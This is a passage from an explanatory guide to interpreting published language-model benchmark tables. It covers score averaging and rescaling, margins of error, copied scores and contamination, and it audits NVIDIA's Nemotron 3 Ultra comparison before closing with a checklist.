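The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they excluded six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the results come from benchmarks on which fine-tuning worked. The results also provide little evidence about long written answers, reasoning models or models with more than 14 billion parameters.

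This method also takes more computation than a direct test, because it needs several fine-tuning runs for every model and benchmark instead of one evaluation. Zhang and colleagues reply that a tester could use fewer benchmarks, since models rank similarly across them. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, however, and some companies make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues would like benchmark developers to supply training data.

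Like the adjusted GSM8K scores, the results after fine-tuning matter mainly to people who plan to fine-tune a model themselves. Zhang and colleagues keep direct evaluation for models that are used as released, and they recommend publishing results from both direct evaluation and evaluation after fine-tuning.

To compare corpora, a researcher can combine the two methods by training a model on each corpus with the same recipe and then fine-tuning all the models in the same way before the test. As in the study of 56 models, any lead that disappears after fine-tuning was probably due to earlier training on tasks like those in the test.

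## How to read a published benchmark table

Few published tables come from experiments as controlled as DataDecide or train-before-test. Most compare a developer's new model with older ones that differ from it in many ways. Readers can still use such a table to answer some questions, but they need to know how the scores were produced.

### From question scores to a table entry

The same answers can give two different MMLU scores. Suppose a test has 900 law questions and 100 biology questions, and a model gets 50% of the law questions and 80% of the biology questions right. Its average over all questions is 53%, while the average of its two subject scores is 65%.

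*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives both averages for six models, all tested with five solved examples and lettered options. Four of them are:

| Model | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.23 | 59.54 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.25 | 60.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.42 | 72.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.36 | 76.44 |

The subject average was higher for all six models, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so they must have done worse in the subjects with more questions. Qwen3 1.7B leads Gemma 3 4B by 0.02 points on one average and by 0.73 on the other. A table that mixed Qwen's question average with Gemma's subject average would put Gemma ahead by 1.3 points. Gu and colleagues chose the subject average for OLMES because it better represents the range of fields, and they found that the choice usually makes little difference. This holds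 only if every model in the table gets the same kind of average.

Both averages hide large differences between subjects. Qwen3 8B scored 45% in its weakest subject and 94% in its strongest.

Some tables also rescale scores to correct for guessing, as the second Open LLM Leaderboard and DataComp-LM did:

```
rescaled score = 100 × (raw score - chance) / (100 - chance)
```

Some tables rescale scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 100. On a test with four options, 25% becomes 0 and 40% becomes 20. A gap of 3 raw points grows to 4 on a four-option test and to 6 on a two-option test, but stays at 3 on a test with written answers, where guessing scores 0. Rescaling therefore gives multiple-choice tests more weight in an average, especially those with few options.

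Hugging Face illustrates the effect of rescaling with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. Model A has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40, which is below chance, becomes −20. If below-chance scores count as 0, B leads with an average of 5 against 2. If the −20 is kept, B's average is −5 and A leads again. To reproduce a rescaled average, a reader needs to know whether the table counts below-chance scores as 0.

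Rescaling scores to account for guessing can change which test looks hardest. In June 2024, the leaderboard's models had lower raw scores on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA, but GPQA was harder relative to guessing because its questions have four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have up to ten.

An overall average also depends on which benchmarks go into it. In the GPT-NeoX-20B comparison, ten arithmetic tasks produced most of the difference in average five-shot gains. IFEval, one of the leaderboard's six tests, checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, which favours chat models regardless of how much science they know. Someone with a particular use in mind will learn more from the individual scores than from the average.

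### Margins of error

When each question scores 0 or 1, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is:

```
SE = sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )
95% margin = 1.96 × SE
```

For a model that answers half of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,172. That is 0.0146, or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 2.9 points either way. The margin depends on the accuracy and much more on the number of questions:

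| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 60% | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 50% | 2.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 7.7 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that they often are not. MGSM consists of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. In results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent, but 1.62 when he grouped each problem with its translations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

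Coding tests often give a model many attempts at each problem. Averaging over the attempts reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the noise from having few problems, and HumanEval has only 164. In an example from Miller, where the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even unlimited attempts cut the variance by only two thirds. With 32 attempts per problem, the HumanEval margin of error would fall from 7.7 points to about 4.6.

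For a difference between models A and B, the standard error is:

```
SE of difference = sqrt( SE_A² + SE_B² - 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )
```

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. It is usually positive because models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a smaller margin of error than comparing their total scores.

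Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 550 and both are wrong on 320. Only A is right on 80, and only B is right on 50, so A scores 63% and B scores 60%. If we ignore the correlation between their results, the margin of error for the 3-point difference is 4.3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question reduces the margin to 2.2 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

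Most published tables contain only totals. The harness can save the result for every question, and Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences and their standard errors. Without these, a reader can set r, the correlation between the two models' per-question scores, to 0, which will usually make the margin of error too wide.

These margins do not account for the choice of prompt or for differences in training, so even a lead much larger than the margin does not show how the model would do with another prompt or why it scored higher.

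### Copied scores

Developers often save time by copying rival models' scores from earlier reports. In 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested how well such scores hold up. They ran 25 models through HELM on all 57 subjects, with the same five solved examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. Each model had to write the letter of its answer. These are some of the results:

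| Model | Developer's score | HELM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

For 18 of the 25 models, the developer's MMLU score was within 2 points of HELM's. But the differences were large enough to change the order of some models with similar scores. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures and trailed it by 4.3 in HELM's. Mistral 7B went from 3.4 points ahead of Phi-2 to 1.8 behind. The margin of error on MMLU is under 1 point, so the choice of questions can't explain changes of this size.

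All eight models with closed weights scored lower in HELM, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average. Developers of closed models may have used more favourable prompts. Mai and Liang also note that OpenAI and Google tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders cannot use. But some of the gap may come from HELM's set-up, since chat models don't always reply with a single letter. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction, and Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's conversation format. HELM's scores are therefore better for comparing models, but not necessarily closer to each model's best performance.

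Testing two models by different methods can reverse their ranking, even when every number is accurate. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's score came from a procedure in which the model reasoned before answering, while GPT-4's came from an ordinary five-shot test. On the five-shot test, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

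A more recent case is *OPEN-1B* (2026), which compares a new model trained on 400 billion tokens with OLMo 2 1B, trained on 4 trillion. The paper copies most of OLMo's scores from an earlier report but gives its own calculation of OLMo's average over the ten OLMES tasks. OLMo leads on that average, 61.5 to 50.1. Yet on ARC-Challenge, one of the ten tasks, the table gives OLMo 26.1 and Open-1B 36.2. OLMo's copied score is close to guessing, which would be strange for a model that does so well on the whole suite. It may come from the letter format alone, while Open-1B's score is the better of its cloze and letter scores. In that case, Open-1B's 10-point lead on ARC-Challenge comes mostly from the difference in scoring rather than from better knowledge of science.

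A single developer can also change its scoring method between models. NVIDIA listed an MMLU accuracy of 86.01% for its Nemotron 3 Super base model in April 2026. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) listed 84.14% for the successor. The newer model may not be worse, because the metric changed from "acc" to "exact match", which normally means the model writes its answer.

### Auditing a base-model table from 2026

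NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares the company's new base model with four others and claims "significantly higher accuracy" for the new model. These rows show about half of the comparison.

| Benchmark | Set-up | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5-shot, acc | 89.08 | 87.60 | 86.50 | 87.82 | 87.35 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5-shot, written reasoning | 79.07 | 69.15 | 65.78 | 63.26 | 67.42 |
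| GPQA | 5-shot, written reasoning | 50.00 | 43.43 | 34.85 | 31.82 | 34.85 |
| GSM8K | 8-shot, written reasoning | 88.10 | 91.05 | 85.37 | 84.38 | 91.21 |
| MATH | 4-shot, exact match | 82.00 | 68.40 | 57.58 | 60.12 | 62.88 |
| HumanEval | 32 attempts per problem | 83.84 | 78.20 | 78.16 | 61.85 | 66.71 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25-shot, acc_norm | 97.35 | 95.82 | 96.59 | 95.22 | 97.27 |
| WinoGrande | 5-shot, acc | 79.32 | 84.21 | 85.24 | 83.43 | 82.08 |

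Nemotron has the highest score on 10 of the 16 benchmarks that don't use very long documents, and the lowest on two, PIQA and WinoGrande.

NVIDIA gives the metric for every row and the number of examples for nearly all of them, which is more than many developers do. The question format is harder to determine. ARC-Challenge is labeled "25-shot, acc_norm", which meant the cloze format on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, but *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the smaller model, explains that the company changed this task to present all the options at once. Scores of 95% to 97% are consistent with that change, since even Llama-3-70B scored only 69.0% on cloze questions in Gu and colleagues' tests. These scores are therefore not comparable with those on the old leaderboard.

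The row labelled GPQA probably covers only the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. Each of the five scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 198, and none of the other four models' scores would be possible on the full set of 448 questions. With only 198 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is about 10 points.

NVIDIA evaluated Nemotron with its own software package built on the harness. The evaluation section links to the package but gives no version number. The package's documentation, *lm-evaluation-harness*, lists NVIDIA's own versions of MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and other tasks alongside the standard ones. Anyone reproducing the table would need the exact package version and task names as well as the harness version.

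It is less clear who produced the rivals' scores. NVIDIA names the package as the source only for Nemotron's results. The GPQA figures suggest that all five models answered the same 198 questions, and each ARC figure corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,172. This makes a shared set-up likely, but NVIDIA does not confirm it.

#### Training differences

All five are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters. Nemotron has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives:

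```
6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations
```

*GLM-4.5* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 23 trillion training tokens for that model, or 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nemotron thus had about 1.5 times as much training compute, despite training on fewer tokens. NVIDIA's table omits the rivals' token counts. Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, but NVIDIA's page on the instruction-tuned version, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, lists everything about its training data as undisclosed.

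NVIDIA discloses much more about its data, and some of that data closely resembles the tests. It generated pretraining questions from the training splits of many public benchmarks, copying their "task structure, domain, difficulty, and answer format" but leaving out the test splits. In a trial on a related model, adding this data during another 100 billion tokens of training raised GPQA from 30.8% to 41.9% and MMLU-Pro from 64.8% to 66.6%. The 11.1-point GPQA gain is larger than Nemotron's 6.6-point lead over Kimi K2 on what appears to be the same test. Some of the gain may reflect better reasoning, but the trial can't separate that from practice with the task.

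The HumanEval comparison has a similar problem. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval and used other models to write roughly 15 million problems based on them. Ultra's data is adapted from Super's, so it probably includes these problems. For a different set of synthetic code, NVIDIA removed exact copies of benchmark solutions and any sample whose embedding similarity to a benchmark problem was above 0.8. As the search of Olmo 3's data showed, such filters can miss many reworded questions.

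The other models may have had similar training. For example, GLM-4.5's developers added instruction data and synthetic reasoning data during midtraining. But without comparable details for all five models, nobody can tell how much this training favours one over another.

NVIDIA also made many candidate models by averaging the weights of different saved versions, then chose one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code as its final model. This is a sensible way to build a model, but choosing by benchmark scores tends to favour candidates that were slightly lucky on those benchmarks.

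#### Which comparisons hold up

The verdicts below assume that NVIDIA ran all five models the same way. The margins treat the two scores in each comparison as independent, so comparing the models question by question would probably be more precise.

| Comparison | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron is ahead of all four rivals on MMLU-Pro and MATH | Supported | Its smallest leads are 9.9 and 13.6 points |
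| Nemotron is ahead of all four on MMLU | Weak | The 1.3-point lead exceeds the 0.7-point margin, but a change of prompt could reverse it |
| Nemotron is ahead on GPQA | Supported against three rivals, weak against Kimi K2 | The lead over Kimi K2 is 6.6 points, with a margin of about 10 |
| Nemotron is ahead on HumanEval | Supported against DeepSeek and Mistral, weak against Kimi K2 and GLM | The last two are less than 6 points behind on only 164 problems |
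| Nemotron is ahead of Mistral Large 3 on ARC-Challenge | Unsupported | The lead is a single question |
| Nemotron is behind Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2 on GSM8K | Supported | The gaps are about 3 points, with a margin of 2.3 |
| Nemotron is behind DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM on WinoGrande | Supported | The gaps are 4 to 6 points, with a margin of about 3 |
| Nemotron would be the best of the five after fine-tuning | Unsupported | NVIDIA did not give the five models equal preparation |
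| NVIDIA's data or model design is better | Unsupported | Size, compute, data and design all differ |

The table compares Nemotron with four rivals on 16 benchmarks, which makes 64 comparisons. Even if the models were equally good, about three of the differences would exceed the 95% margin by chance. This is a reason for some caution about the GSM8K result, which is close to its margin, but not about the MMLU-Pro and MATH results.

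Nemotron's large lead over Kimi K2 on MMLU-Pro may not mean that it knows much more. It leads by 9.9 points on MMLU-Pro, where the model has to write out its reasoning, but by only 1.5 points on MMLU, where the model picks an option. NVIDIA included worked solutions and other instruction-style data in pretraining, which may have prepared Nemotron better for written reasoning. The answer-extraction rule might also suit some models better than others.

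GLM-4.5's score of 0.00 on a test with 128,000-token documents is suspicious, because its developers had trained the model on sequences of that length. The released base model may come from an earlier training stage, or something may have gone wrong in the test. NVIDIA's score of 92.49 for Nemotron may be accurate, but the 92-point gap doesn't measure how much better Nemotron handles long documents.

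### A checklist

Some recent reports make this audit much easier. *MobileMoE* (2026) gives the harness task name, number of examples and metric for each of its 14 basic benchmarks. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) lists the number of questions and describes its MMLU scoring as zero-shot, using length-adjusted answer texts, so readers can tell that its MMLU scores are not comparable with five-shot scores based on answer letters.

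For any table, it helps to check the following in order:

1. Decide what the table is supposed to show: that a model works well as released, that it is a good one to fine-tune, or that a dataset or design is better.
2. Find out who ran each score. Treat small differences between copied scores as unknown.
3. Check that every model had the same questions, format, examples, scoring rule and harness version.
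4. Check how the table averages and rescales scores.
5. Work out the margin of error, using question-by-question results if they are available.
6. Compare the models' sizes, training tokens and compute.
7. Look for instruction data, questions modelled on the benchmarks, and searches for leaked test questions.
8. If the claim is about data or design, look for models that differ only in that respect, and for repeated training runs.

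Someone choosing a model to use as released can put most weight on steps 2 to 5. Training that prepares a model for a test is an advantage if it also improves the model at the user's own task, but leaked questions are still a problem because they raise scores without that benefit. Explaining the scores requires all eight steps.

| Kind of table | Choosing a model to use as released | Choosing a model to fine-tune | Crediting a dataset or design |
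|---|---|---|---|
| Scores copied from several reports | Weak evidence, and only from large gaps | Very weak evidence | No evidence |
| Released models, all run in one set-up | Good evidence for similar tasks and prompts | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence |
| Released models, all given the same fine-tuning first | Indirect evidence | Good evidence for similar tasks | Weak evidence |
| New models that differ in one respect, with repeated runs | Useful only if these models are the candidates | Good evidence if all get the same fine-tuning | Good evidence at the sizes tested |

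*HobbyLM* (2026) has a careful example of the second kind. Its developer ran every model zero-shot through harness version 0.4.9.1, after checking the set-up on two models with published averages. MicroLlama scored 42.23, against a published 42.36, and TinyLlama scored 52.75, against 52.99. The table is therefore a good guide to how these models perform on the seven benchmarks. But the ranking mostly follows the number of training tokens, and the models ahead of the 500-million-parameter HobbyLM were trained on at least 7.5 times as many. Another HobbyLM, with 130 million parameters, beat three models trained on 5 to 30 times as much text. An efficient design might be the reason, but so might the training text, which also differed.

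Developers sometimes state these limits. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls its comparison with published models "contextual rather than a controlled comparison", because the test set-ups and training budgets differ and its own training data included GSM8K's training questions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses the same harness code and five-shot letter format for the models its team tested, but warns that the models differ in data, architecture and training recipe. It uses the table to show where a new model stands among existing ones, without attributing its position to any single factor.
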